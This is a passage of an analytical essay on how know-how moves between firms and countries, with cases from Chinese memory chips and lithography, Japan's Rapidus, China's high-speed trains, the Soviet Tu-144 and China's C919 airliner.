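The document was not enough on its own either. CXMT allegedly planned to complete development by July 2017 and start making 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM* dates CXMT's first chips, of the older 22-nanometre class, to 2019 and its 18-nanometre class to 2023, seven years after Samsung's. A recipe tuned to one factory's machines needs retuning on another's, and CXMT also had to build its factory and find customers. CXMT has said that its technology came from the files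 of Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, so it may not have relied only on the Korean recipe.

### CXMT's lag in late 2026

CXMT has since gained ground. In September 2026 *Китай догоняет гигантов памяти NAND и DRAM без EUV-литографии* (2026), a Russian news article, reported an estimate by the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association that China was about two years behind South Korea in DRAM and three in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), down from a gap of about five years not long before. The association represents an industry that wants government support, so it has some reason to understate the gap. But sales figures also point to rapid progress. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that CXMT had 9.5 percent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter, the fourth-largest share, and a net profit of 132 billion yuan in the first nine months. A worldwide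 memory shortage helped by raising prices.

HBM is harder to make. It stacks DRAM chips and connects them with vertical wires so that an AI processor can read them quickly. CXMT planned to start limited production of a version called HBM3E in late 2026, although only 20 to 30 percent of its output worked, compared with about 70 percent at the Korean market leader, SK Hynix. These yields come from unnamed sources quoted in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. One of them added that CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

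Stacking turns small differences in skill into large differences in yield. Suppose that each layer goes on successfully with probability p, that failures are independent, and that one bad layer ruins the stack. A stack of n layers then works with probability

Y = pⁿ

With eight layers, a yield of 25 percent requires a success rate of 84 percent per layer, and a yield of 70 percent requires 95.6 percent. In this simplified model, CXMT would be failing on about one layer in six and SK Hynix on about one in 23.

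*턱밑까지 쫓아온 中 메모리···HBM 세대 격차 한 단계, 기술 격차는 3년* (신, 2026) puts China's lag in HBM yield and performance at three to five years. In November, *中CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차* (고, 2026) reported that CXMT was advancing in DRAM but not narrowing the HBM gap. The former Samsung engineers knew a great deal about ordinary DRAM, but CXMT would have learned little about stacking DRAM from their recipe, which dated from 2016.

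### A lithography machine and its suppliers

Lithography projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Most chips need only deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, but the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose much shorter wavelength can draw finer lines in a single pass. A factory without EUV can reach similar sizes by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, but each extra pass adds cost and another chance of error. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of commercial EUV machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

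Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a prototype EUV machine had been built in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had built it by reverse engineering. China had been recruiting chip experts abroad since 2019, offering signing bonuses of at least 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light source technology. The machine was complete in early 2025 and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

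Reuters's sources said that without the ASML veterans, reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible. This is among the clearest statements that know-how moves with people, though the sources may have wanted to praise the recruits. The team also had about 100 recent graduates disassembling parts from old machines. A camera over each desk recorded the work, and anyone who reassembled a part received a bonus. The project was trying to turn what its workers learned by hand into a record that others could use.

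ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its machines came in 2019. China's project would be several times faster if it met its target, but that target is to make working chips on a prototype, which is an earlier milestone than producing chips for sale.

Reuters reports that the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because of its optics. ASML buys its mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss, which takes months to make one. An ASML engineer knows what a mirror must do and how to install it, but has probably never polished one. Jacobs argues in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality* that much of the know-how is spread over thousands of suppliers in the United States, Europe and Japan, and calls the prototype a nonfunctional patchwork of salvaged parts. Reuters reports instead that the machine runs, but both say it has not produced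 a chip.

Later news supports the view that suppliers are the bottleneck. In autumn 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source that it said had 90 percent Chinese components, and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives the prototype's output as 15 watts, while ASML's production machines need about 250 or more. Experts interviewed by Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. They suspected that such announcements were partly meant to attract funds and to persuade Washington that export controls were pointless.

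China has done better with DUV. In July 2026, Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that production of Chinese machines had begun, for limited use. SMIC and the electronics company Huawei were testing the most advanced model, and Huawei was funding and coordinating the suppliers. In *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, Stanciuc (2026) quoted a Bernstein analyst as saying that a prototype achieves nothing unless thousands of vendors and customers act together. Even the Chinese machine used projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Getting the lenses indirectly was evidently easier than learning to make them.

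### The American rule of October 2022

In October 2022 the United States tried to cut off the flow of experienced people by barring American citizens and permanent residents from helping Chinese plants develop or make advanced chips unless they had a licence. The rule defined advanced chips as logic chips at about 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below and flash memory with 128 or more layers. Within days, American equipment makers began pulling staff out of Chinese factories, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there.

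Chinese firms did not stall at those thresholds, as they should have if Americans had been essential. In 2023, SMIC's 7-nanometre process reached volume production and CXMT reached the 18-nanometre class. By 2026, the flash-memory maker YMTC had 270-layer chips, about a year behind South Korea by the industry association's estimate.

But the rule may still have slowed Chinese chipmakers. People involved in the EUV project told Reuters that the restrictions had held China back for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. The same package restricted equipment, and Chinese subsidies grew in response, so comparing progress before and after the rule cannot isolate the effect of losing Americans. The rule did not cover the engineers who mattered most at CXMT and SMIC, who came from South Korea and Taiwan. Many of the ASML recruits were Chinese-born and had worked in the Netherlands.

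### Refugee chemists and Huguenot weavers

Companies choose whom to hire, and usually hire for products they already intend to push, so progress after a hire may have happened anyway. Economic historians have cleaner evidence from people who moved because they were persecuted, since companies had less choice over who came.

In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) studied chemists who fled to the United States after the Nazis dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities in 1933. They compared American patents in the refugees' fields with American patents in the fields of other German chemists, before and after 1933. Patenting by American inventors rose 31 percent more in the refugees' fields. Because the refugees might have picked fields that were about to boom in America, they also used the fields of all dismissed chemists, wherever they ended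 up, to predict where patenting would grow, and still found a substantial increase.

The gain came from new people entering those fields, while Americans who already worked in them did not become more productive. This is what one would expect if refugees contributed mainly by training others, as the Soviet experts did in China, where their pupils later ran schools of their own. However, patents measure invention and provide little evidence of whether a factory can make the product.

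*Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (Hornung, 2014) studies whether skilled immigrants raised productivity. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, many Huguenots (French Protestants) skilled in textile work settled in Prussia. Hornung matched lists of the settlers from 1700 to records of Prussian textile workshops in 1802 and found that workshops were more productive in towns where Huguenots had made up a larger share of the population. Huguenots may have gone to towns that were already promising, so he relied on the fact that Prussia's rulers steered them to places that had lost people in the Thirty Years' War. This approach works only if those losses had no effect on productivity in 1802 except through Huguenot settlement, which is hard to prove after more than a century and a half.

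Chemists and weavers could practise most of their craft with equipment that their new country already had or could easily make, but the ASML veterans needed Zeiss's mirrors. China will therefore probably gain less from hiring lithography engineers than the historical cases suggest.

### Rapidus and willing teachers

Japan's Rapidus is learning from a foreign company that agreed to teach it. A group of large Japanese companies set it up in August 2022, with government money, to make 2-nanometre chips, although no Japanese factory had made logic chips more advanced than about 40 nanometres. That December IBM, which had shown a 2-nanometre test chip in 2021, agreed to share its process. Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to work beside IBM's staff in Albany, New York, as Taiwan had once sent trainees to RCA. It also bought an EUV machine from ASML, which sent engineers to install it.

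In July 2025, 31 months after its agreement with IBM, Rapidus announced working 2-nanometre transistors from its pilot line in northern Japan. SMIC had Liang and thousands of engineers, but no EUV machine and no company willing to teach it, and it took about six years from his arrival to bring a process three generations older into volume production. The comparison favours Rapidus, because making a few working transistors is much easier than making millions of working chips.

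IBM could not teach Rapidus everything either, because it sold its chip factories in 2015. Its staff know how to develop a process but have not recently had to raise yields in mass production. Rapidus set 2027 as its date for volume production and will have to learn how to raise yields largely by itself.

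## High-speed trains in China

In 2004, four foreign companies competed to sell know-how to China's train makers, whereas its chipmakers have mostly had to hire engineers away from firms that would not teach them. China then had no reliable high-speed train of its own. By the end of 2025 it had more than 50,000 kilometres of high-speed line, the largest network in the world, according to Global Times' *China to advance 400-km/h rail technology, expand network in 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

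### Chinese trains before the foreign deals

The Ministry of Railways, which controlled the trains, the track and most of the companies that made them, began pushing for faster trains in 1990. According to an article by the Chinese magazine Caixin on ChinaFile, none of the early models went faster than 200 kilometres an hour. One, the Lanjian, ran between Guangzhou and Shenzhen from 2001 but broke down so often that it sometimes stood idle.

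The most ambitious attempt was the China Star, which had a top speed of 270 km/h. Its chief engineer, Liu Youmei, wanted to show that Chinese engineers could build such a train without foreign firms, and his team tested it in north-eastern China in 2003. That March, Liu Zhijun, who preferred to buy foreign technology, took over the ministry. Experts at a forum later that year found "a significant gap" between the China Star and foreign trains in technology, maturity and reliability, and the ministry dropped the project. One attendee told Caixin that the minister had invited only the experts he needed and that the decision was political.

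How far China lagged behind foreign train makers before it bought their technology is disputed. A ministry spokesman later said that China might have needed more than a decade to catch up alone, but he was defending the decision to buy. Chinese engineers could evidently build a fast prototype, but they had not shown that they could build a fleet reliable enough for daily service.

### The 2004 tender

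On 17 June 2004 the ministry invited bids for trains that could run at 200 km/h on existing lines. As Barrett (2014) explains in *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development*, a foreign firm had to sign a technology-transfer agreement with a Chinese manufacturer before it could bid. It also had to hand over later improvements and let the trains carry a Chinese trademark. China was trading market access for technology, and it later sought the same bargain from suppliers of its C919 airliner through joint ventures.

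Siemens asked for 350 million yuan (then about $42 million) per train and €390 million for the technology, and left up to 50 items in the tender unanswered. The ministry rejected its bid, and Siemens came back in 2005 with lower prices and, according to ChinaFile, a technology fee of €80 million. Much of this story comes from Chinese state media, which had an interest in presenting it as a victory for the ministry's negotiators.

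The Japanese firms Hitachi and Nippon Sharyo at first refused to sell their technology. The ministry turned to Kawasaki, which agreed over the objections of other Japanese companies. Hitachi then joined Kawasaki's 2004 consortium. Because several firms made similar trains, one or two refusals could not keep such a large buyer from getting the technology.

The ministry gave the trains a common brand, CRH (China Railway High-speed).

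| Model | Foreign seller | Chinese builder | Trains ordered | How the sellers and builders divided the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRH1 | Bombardier (Canada) | Joint venture in Qingdao | 40 | Not known |
| CRH2 | Kawasaki (Japan) | Sifang, in Qingdao | 60 | 3 imported, 6 from kits, 51 built in China |
| CRH5 | Alstom (France) | Changchun | 60 | 3 imported, 6 from kits, 51 built in China |
| CRH3 | Siemens (Germany) | Tangshan | 60 | 3 imported, 57 built in China |

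The first three orders date from 2004, and the Siemens order, for 300 km/h trains, from November 2005.

Under Alstom's contract, Changchun assembled the six kits entirely from imported equipment, then built the other 51 trains with a growing role for Chinese suppliers. Fondazione Italia Cina (2011) puts the local content of the last batch at 65 percent. Changchun made the bodies and bogies (the wheeled frames under each car), while other Chinese firms made the motors and control systems. According to Alstom, the first imported train arrived 23 months after the order, the first kit-built train after 27 months and the first three locally built trains after 28. Local manufacture therefore took only five months longer than importing, although the early trains still contained many foreign parts.

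China seems to have paid little for the know-how compared with the trains themselves. Ministry officials said they had paid 2.3 billion yuan in technology fees, while a former senior science official put the fees at $500 million by the end of 2006. These estimates are between 4 and 7 percent of the 55.3 billion yuan the ministry spent on 280 foreign-designed trains in 2006. But the sellers could have recovered part of the cost of teaching through the price of the trains.

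According to Lin, Qin and Xie's *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (2016), Chinese engineers under a typical contract helped adapt the foreign design to Chinese conditions and received blueprints, manufacturing instructions and training. They did not receive the principles behind the design or the supporting data, so they learned "the how but not the why" of building trains. POSCO's engineers had done better because their Japanese advisers gave them the calculation methods for the most important equipment. The training in China was still extensive. Siemens alone trained 1,000 engineers from CNR, the state group that owned the Changchun and Tangshan factories, according to China Briefing's *On the Fast-Track*.

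### From the first CRH trains to the CR450

The first CRH trains began carrying passengers in early 2007. In August 2008 Siemens-designed trains began running at up to 350 km/h on a new line between Beijing and Tianjin. CSR, the state group that owned Sifang, had started to build faster versions of Kawasaki's train. CSR's president said that a 350 km/h model went into production in December 2007. CSR ended its cooperation with Kawasaki in 2008.

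The CRH380 series followed in 2010. The ministry wanted trains that could run between Beijing and Shanghai at 380 km/h, but Kawasaki's experts said no train could keep up that speed along the whole line. When the line opened in June 2011, its trains ran at 300 km/h.

The Fuxing, or CR400, entered service in June 2017 and reached 350 km/h in regular service that September. It replaced the mixture of foreign-derived designs with a common Chinese standard, so that trains from different factories could run coupled together.

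Its successor, the CR450, is meant to carry passengers at 400 km/h. Research on trains of that speed began in 2018, and the railway unveiled two prototypes in December 2024. By August 2026 they had completed a 600,000-kilometre trial but still needed final inspection and certification, according to China Economic Review's *China completes test of next generation of high-speed rail* (2026).

China Daily's *Next-gen higher-speed CR450 trains put on fast track* (2026) credits a CR450 with a record 453 km/h, but an earlier train carrying some of the new equipment may have set it. The Korean journalist 최, in *中 시속 400㎞ 고속철 'X' 내년 상업운행, 청두~충칭 50분*, dates the record to 2023, before the CR450 prototypes appeared, and a railway official said in August 2026 that the prototypes had not yet taken their maximum-speed test.

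A railway plan released in October 2026 gave no date for 400 km/h services. The first route will most likely be a line between Chengdu and Chongqing, due to open in 2027.

Counting from the 2004 contracts, China took a little over two years to build its first train locally and about 13 to produce a standard design of its own that ran faster than any foreign train in regular service. Speed alone makes the Chinese trains look more advanced than they are, however. China built long, straight lines for them, while French and Japanese trains stay at or below about 320 km/h partly because of noise, cost and older track. Siemens had already designed a train for 350 km/h before China ordered from it.

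### Parts that stayed foreign

Brakes are the clearest case of continued dependence on foreign technology. In 2004 China's economic planners let the German firm Knorr-Bremse build a wholly owned factory in Suzhou, which allowed it to sell brakes without transferring the technology. By 2012 the company had supplied 80 percent of the brake components on Chinese high-speed trains.

Other important parts stayed foreign too. In March 2009 the ministry ordered 100 trains from the Tangshan and Changchun factories for about 39 billion yuan, with electrical equipment and bogies from Siemens. DW's *Full Speed Ahead* (2009) gives Siemens's share as €750 million, or roughly a sixth of the total. CSR had supposedly stopped working with Kawasaki in 2008, but in October 2009 The Auto Channel (2009) reported an order for 350 km/h trains using Kawasaki's technology, from which Japanese makers of motors and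 brakes also expected to benefit.

The railway operator now promotes Chinese-made wheelsets, pantographs (the arms that collect current from the overhead wire) and high-voltage cable connectors for the CR450, according to Kenh14's *"Con rồng" của Trung Quốc liên tiếp phá kỷ lục*. This suggests that Chinese suppliers took about 20 years from the first contracts to master some of the most heavily stressed parts, at least for the highest speeds. It does not show when ordinary trains stopped using imported parts.

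### The Wenzhou collision

On 23 July 2011, lightning damaged signalling equipment near Wenzhou, on China's east coast. One train had stopped because of the fault and was moving off slowly. The damaged equipment wrongly showed that the track was clear, and a second train hit the first from behind. Carriages fell from a viaduct and 40 people died.

The government's report, published that December, blamed serious design flaws in the signalling equipment, which a Chinese state institute had developed. It also blamed the ministry for approving the equipment without proper checks and railway staff for handling the fault badly, and it held 54 officials responsible. The main failures were in signalling and management rather than in the trains China had learned to build from Kawasaki and others. A country that buys a train design benefits from the maker's testing, but it does not acquire an organisation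 that tests everything else as carefully.

The network's expansion slowed after the crash. The government temporarily stopped approving new railway projects, ordered safety checks and reduced speeds on many lines. CNR recalled 54 CRH380 trains because of repeated faults. Part of the slowdown had begun before the crash. Liu Zhijun had lost his post over corruption in February, and his successor had announced in April that top speeds would fall to 300 km/h. Trains did not run at 350 km/h again for six years.

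### Absorbed, copied or newly designed?

Kawasaki said its contract let China use the technology only at home, and in 2010 its lawyers looked into whether CSR was using Kawasaki's patents in trains for export. The same year, Alstom's Asia-Pacific head claimed that about 90 percent of the high-speed technology used in China came from foreign partnerships or equipment. Alstom's chief executive later accused Siemens of letting important know-how leak to Chinese firms through its partnership, and said Alstom had been more careful.

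The ministry replied that Chinese engineers had "digested" the foreign technology and improved it into something distinctively Chinese. Fitzpatrick (2013) reported in *Did China steal Japan's high-speed train?* that its spokesman said China's system and Japan's Shinkansen "cannot be mentioned in the same breath". Some Chinese engineers were more modest. One said they were "just standing on the shoulders of giants", and Liu Youmei, whose China Star train had lost out, complained that "we don't understand the core technology".

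Much of this quarrel was about ownership, which matters for exports but shows little about what Chinese engineers could do. The ministry had paid for the technology and Kawasaki had agreed to supply it, so "theft" poorly describes what happened inside China. ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021), which is highly critical of China's rail policy, argues that the transfers were forced and that such conditions, unlike local-content rules, are unusual in large rail projects.

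The critics were probably right about the CRH380's engineering. An engineer at a Siemens subsidiary called it a CRH3 with a reshaped nose, although CSR's version was based on Kawasaki's train, not the CRH3. The 2009 orders also show how much the CRH380 relied on foreign parts. The critics' argument is weaker for the Fuxing and weaker still for the CR450. Zhao Hongwei, chief researcher at the China Academy of Railway Sciences, told China Daily that "we have no reference from other countries to work from". She has a professional interest in saying so, but no foreign railway runs a 400 km/h train that China could have copied.

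### Did the technology spread to other firms?

Lin and colleagues tested whether the imported technology led to further invention. CSR and CNR had 33 affiliated firms in 25 cities when the transfers began. The study compared patent applications in those cities with applications elsewhere, before and after 2004. In simplified form, it calculated

effect = (R₁ − O₁) − (R₀ − O₀)

Here R₁ is the growth in patents for the transferred technologies in cities with CSR or CNR firms, and O₁ is the growth in patents for other technologies in the same cities. R₀ and O₀ are the same figures for the remaining cities. The subtractions remove the effects of citywide booms and of nationwide booms in a technology.

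Patenting in the transferred technologies rose 42 percent more than this comparison would predict. When Lin and colleagues left out CSR, CNR and their certified suppliers, the effect fell to about 20 percent, so roughly half of it came from firms directly involved in the trains. They also repeated the calculation 100 times with randomly chosen technologies that had not been transferred, and found a significant gain only three times.

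The study's main weakness is that the state was also paying for research in the same fields. In 2008 the science ministry committed nearly 10 billion yuan to a high-speed rail programme that involved 25 universities and 51 laboratories and research centres. Gains outside the rail firms were larger in cities with strong university research in related subjects. The study cannot separate the extra patenting that came from foreign know-how from the extra patenting that came from this money. Most of the growth would also have happened anyway. Between 2004 and 2010 patents in the transferred technologies grew more than sixfold in the rail cities and almost fivefold in the others.

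### Why trains went faster than engines

Chinese factories built their first trains to Alstom's design 28 months after the order. China took 34 years to make the Spey jet engine wholly from Chinese parts, although Rolls-Royce had also sold it a licence and it had some experience of building engines. A willing seller therefore cannot fully explain why China could build the trains so quickly.

High-speed rail was already a mature technology when China bought it. Japan had run high-speed trains since 1964 and France since 1981, and Alstom's trains had covered two billion kilometres by 2004, according to China Daily (2004). Foreign operators had therefore found most of the faults before China bought the trains, whereas a new jet engine has to prove its reliability in service. Trains also have no part as hard to make as a modern turbine blade.

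The sellers were also unusually eager. Alstom was offering to transfer its technology months before the tender and had already done so in South Korea, as Alstom's *From Savigliano to Changchun* (2006) notes. Each firm knew that if it held back, a rival could win the world's largest market. Knorr-Bremse entered that market without transferring its technology, and its brakes remained dominant for years. China may have been slow to replace them because they were hard to make, or because it could keep buying them.

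Huge orders then gave the factories years of practice. China's fleet of trains that can run at 300 to 350 km/h grew from 1,018 in 2014 to 3,149 in 2025, nearly all of it from domestic plants. ITIF estimates that CRRC, formed when CSR and CNR merged, has about 95 percent of the market. The makers of the WS-10 fighter engine had neither such orders nor steady funding for most of its development.

Finally, the factories that received the technology had built ordinary trains for decades and were able to absorb it. It is less clear how much the engineers behind China's earlier fast trains contributed. ChinaFile says that Zhuzhou, which had led much of the research on those trains, was shut out of the transfers, while Lin and colleagues list it among the four firms that received a complete set of train-making technology.

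## Two state airliners: the Soviet Tu-144 and China's C919

China bought its high-speed trains as a mature product from companies that were eager to sell. The Soviet Union had neither advantage when it decided in 1963 to build a supersonic airliner, because Britain and France had only just started work on Concorde and did not intend to share it. Soviet agents stole what they could, and Soviet factories built the Tu-144, which carried passengers for seven months. China began the C919, an ordinary short- and medium-haul jet, in 2008 and bought the engines and most of the difficult systems from Western firms.

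### First into the air

The Soviet government wanted the Tu-144 to fly by the end of 1968. Tupolev's design bureau, which had copied the B-29 as the Tu-4, first flew it on December 31. Concorde's makers had planned to fly first, in February 1968, but postponed the flight by 13 months while they fixed problems and tested components.

| | Tu-144 | Concorde |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | 31 December 1968 | 2 March 1969 |
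| First supersonic flight | 5 June 1969 | 1 October 1969 |
| First flight at Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound) | 26 May 1970 | 4 November 1970 |
| First passenger service | 1 November 1977 | January 1976 |
| Last passenger service | 1 June 1978 | 2003 |

The Soviet lead lasted until both aircraft entered commercial service. Aeroflot, the state airline, flew the Tu-144 on a single route of about 3,100 kilometres, from Moscow to Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan, and carried mail and freight for almost two years before it began carrying passengers. NASA, which used a Tu-144 for research in the 1990s, counts 102 passenger flights. According to other accounts, only 55 of those flights carried passengers and the rest carried only cargo.

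### What the spies obtained

By the longest estimates, Soviet agents collected material on Concorde from about 1959 to the mid-1970s. Klein writes for History.com that Sergei Pavlov, the head of Aeroflot's Paris office, recruited French communists and paid informants to get inside the Toulouse factory of Concorde's French maker. In 1965 French agents arrested Pavlov as he left a restaurant with plans of the landing gear and brakes, and France deported him. Two Czechoslovaks, either priests or men dressed as priests, helped smuggle microfilm out of France in toothpaste tubes, and a French court jailed them in 1967. Another agent, Sergei Fabiev, operated until 1977. Investigators had decoded messages in which Moscow congratulated him on obtaining the complete plans of Concorde, and he received a 20-year sentence.

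The largest known haul of documents came from Britain. Farber (2023), in *Professor Unmasks Russian Spy Who Stole the Secrets of Concorde*, reports that a spy codenamed Ace passed 90,000 pages to the Soviet Union in the 1970s, including designs for Concorde's Olympus 593 engines. The evidence comes from the archive of Vasiliy Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected, and shows what the KGB received but not whether Tupolev's engineers used it.

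The dates limit how much the documents could have helped. Ace's pages arrived after the Tu-144 first flew, so they could not have shaped the prototype, though they could have helped with later versions. Pavlov's landing-gear plans came early enough to help but covered a small part of the aircraft.

The Tu-144's resemblance to Concorde is also weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Jock Lowe, who flew Concorde for 26 years, says in The New European's *The rise and fall of Concordski* that a triangular delta wing was "the only configuration that would work". According to *Tu-144 Tupolev*, a page on an aircraft-data website, the design owed much to studies for two Soviet supersonic bombers that never went into production. The Tu-144 was larger than Concorde and slightly faster. After the prototype, Tupolev's team redesigned the wing almost completely, moved the engines further apart, and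 added two small retractable wings behind the cockpit, called canards, which Concorde lacked. The canards lifted the nose at low speed, so the aircraft could land more slowly.

### Slowing the air before it reaches the engine

Drawings would have been most useful for the air intakes, the ducts in front of the engines. A jet engine's compressor cannot handle air arriving at Mach 2, so the intake has to slow it to about half the speed of sound. Slowing the air also compresses it. If nothing is lost on the way, the pressure rises by a factor of

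(1 + 0.2M²)^3.5

where M is the Mach number. For an ordinary airliner at Mach 0.85, that comes to 1.6. At Mach 2 it is 7.8, so a good supersonic intake does a large share of the engine's compression for free.

Supersonic air is difficult to slow efficiently because it slows through shock waves, thin layers in which the pressure jumps. A single strong shock at Mach 2 wastes about 28 percent of the available pressure. Several weak shocks waste much less, so designers fit movable ramps that hold these shocks in the right places. The ramps must keep adjusting as the speed, the air temperature and the engine's demand for air change. If they are in the wrong position, air can burst back out through the compressor, which is called a surge.

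*Tu 144D*, an unsigned web article, says that intakes and their controls took up more than half of Concorde's wind-tunnel time. The Tu-144 also had automatic ramps, but its intakes were about twice as long as Concorde's. The French Concorde engineer Jean Rech thought the Soviet designers had wrongly assumed they needed the extra length to even out the airflow. The designers later planned to shorten the intakes by ten feet on a version that was never built.

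The Soviet Union also tried to buy what it lacked. It asked Lucas, the British firm that had designed Concorde's electronic engine controls, for help with its own, and asked Concorde's builders to help improve the intakes. Tupolev could not get the Lucas controls because they could also be used in military aircraft. In late 1978, after nearly two decades of spying, the Soviet Union was still asking for a wide range of Concorde technologies. That suggests the stolen papers had not filled the important gaps in its knowledge, although it might also have asked for help with things it half understood to save time.

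### Afterburners at cruising speed

Concorde used its afterburners to take off and accelerate, then switched them off to cruise. The first Tu-144s had to leave theirs on, which used a great deal of fuel. How far an aircraft can fly on a given load of fuel follows from

R = (V / c) × (L / D) × ln(W₀ / W₁)

where V is the speed, L / D is the ratio of lift to drag, and W₀ and W₁ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise. The term c is the fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust, so an engine that needs half as much fuel doubles the range.

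Before Tupolev got the job, Soviet studies had shown that c should be no more than about 1.2 kilograms of fuel an hour per kilogram of thrust. The only suitable engine ready in time, the NK-144, used 1.58, and the version in the first production aircraft used 1.81 at Mach 2. A different engine without an afterburner, begun in 1964, eventually reached 1.22, which by the formula would give 48 percent more range than 1.81. It powered the Tu-144D, which flew freight from 1979. With a full load, the D could fly 5,330 kilometres, less than the roughly 5,800 from Paris to New York, while Concorde could fly 6,470.

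The engineers had the right target from the start but needed about 15 years to reach it. They lacked a working engine, as the makers of China's fighters later did.

The Tu-144's engines and air conditioning also helped make the cabin extremely loud, at 90 to 95 decibels on average. RFE/RL quotes journalists on an early flight who could converse "only with difficulty", and people two seats apart passed notes.

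### Cracks and alarms

Tupolev's factory machined much of the airframe from slabs of aluminium alloy, some over 19 metres long, which seemed advanced at the time. But the slabs contained defects that inspectors had missed, and a crack that started at a defect could run for many metres because there were no joints to stop it. In 1976, a year after the Tu-144 began carrying mail, a test airframe cracked at 70 percent of the load it was designed to withstand in flight.

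The Tu-144S, the first production version, had more than 226 failures in 102 flights totalling 181 hours, or about one every 48 minutes. Instruments, navigation equipment, radios and the autopilot caused most of the trouble. The pilot Aleksandr Larin remembered a flight in January 1978 on which more than 20 systems failed, seven or eight of them before take-off. The crew left anyway because foreign journalists were on board. An alarm siren then sounded for 75 minutes, until the captain had a passenger's pillow stuffed into it. The chief designer and two deputy ministers had to inspect the aircraft before each scheduled departure.

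In May 1978 the first Tu-144D caught fire on a test flight. A fuel line had broken, and eight tonnes of fuel leaked into the wing over 27 minutes. The flight engineers saw odd readings but thought the gauges were wrong. Two of them died in the crash landing, and Tu-144 passenger flights stopped within days.

Missing know-how only partly explains the Tu-144's short career. The government set the date of the first flight five years in advance and timed the first passenger flight for the sixtieth anniversary of the revolution. Tupolev's bureau was working on bombers and other airliners at the same time. Aeroflot never seems to have wanted the aircraft much, since the airline had eight certified Tu-144s available but used them on only one route, once a week. One of the Tu-144's designers, Alexander Poukhov, said in 1998 that it had been 10 to 15 years ahead of what the country could do.

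### The Paris crash

The Tu-144's best-known failure was a crash at the Paris air show on 3 June 1973. A production aircraft finished its display with a steep climb instead of landing. It levelled off at about 4,000 feet, dived, and lost most of its left wing as the crew tried to pull out. All six people on board and eight people on the ground died.

FlightGlobal reports that French and Soviet investigators issued a brief statement eight months after the crash. They found "no abnormality" in the design and called the cause unidentified, but suggested that human error was most likely. They theorized that the crew had swerved on meeting a French Mirage reconnaissance jet, and that an engineer's camera had then fallen and jammed the pilot's controls, but admitted they had no material evidence for this. The engineer's son objected that in such a dive a loose camera would have flown upwards.

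The Mirage was real, and RFE/RL cites a French witness who saw one beside the Tu-144. Bell (1999), introducing the transcript of an American television documentary, repeats the documentary's claim that the Mirage had gone up to photograph the Soviet aircraft for French designers. FlightGlobal finds this explanation odd, because anyone could have photographed the canards on the ground.

FlightGlobal prefers an account in a memoir by senior members of the Tu-144 programme. Investigators found an open, unsealed panel of experimental switches in the wreckage, with two switched on. One controlled a stabilising system that had not been fully adjusted and was inactive while the canards were extended. When the crew retracted the canards after the climb, the system abruptly pushed the nose down. When they extended the canards again near the ground, the system cut out, the controls suddenly responded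 to the pilots' hard pull, and the wing broke. The memoir supports this with flight data.

But its contributors had a reason to prefer a wrongly set switch to a weak wing as the explanation. Iosif Fridlyander, a Soviet expert on aluminium alloys, blamed defects in the metal, and another engineer on the programme wrote that the load was below the design limit when the aircraft broke up. The switch could have caused the dive and the metal could then have failed too early. Tupolev's team later changed the control system and strengthened the airframe.

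### The C919's suppliers

The C919 is a conventional aircraft, close in size and shape to the Airbus A320neo and the Boeing 737 MAX. Comac, the state company that makes it, launched the programme in 2008. The aircraft first flew on 5 May 2017, received its Chinese certificate on 29 September 2022 and entered service with China Eastern Airlines on 28 May 2023.

Comac designed and assembled the airframe, and bought most of the systems inside it.

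| System | Main Western suppliers | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Engines | CFM International, owned by GE of the United States and Safran of France | Complete LEAP-1C engines, imported |
| Central computers and displays | GE | Aviage Systems, half owned by GE and half by the Chinese state aircraft group AVIC |
| Communication and navigation | Rockwell Collins, now Collins Aerospace (United States) | Joint venture with a Chinese state electronics group |
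| Flight controls | Honeywell and Parker (United States) | Joint ventures with AVIC companies |
| Landing gear | Liebherr (Germany) | Joint venture with an AVIC company |

Comac expected its suppliers to find Chinese partners, so in effect they had to form joint ventures to win work on the aircraft. GE gave up the most, putting its business in modular avionics, the kind of central computer it had supplied for Boeing's 787, into its venture with AVIC. CFM gave up the least, since it sold finished engines and kept the means of making them. GE builds their hot core, which contains the turbine blades that Chinese foundries have struggled to make.

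In late May 2025 the United States used that dependence during a trade dispute in which China had restricted exports of critical minerals. The Commerce Department suspended the licences under which American firms sold engines and other technology to Comac. It restored them about five weeks later, in early July, after the two governments had reached a truce.

Comac planned to deliver 50 C919s in 2025, raised the target to 75, and delivered 15, according to Up in the Sky's *Komt concurrent van Airbus en Boeing naar Europa?* (2026). The five-week suspension can explain little of the shortfall, since even at 75 aircraft a year Comac would have built only about seven in that time. Uncertainty about supplies may have done more harm than the suspension, but Comac had evidently promised more aircraft than its factory could build. By 2026 it had built about 50 C919s, including eight prototypes, while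 Airbus delivers around 600 A320-family jets a year.

### What a safety authority asks for

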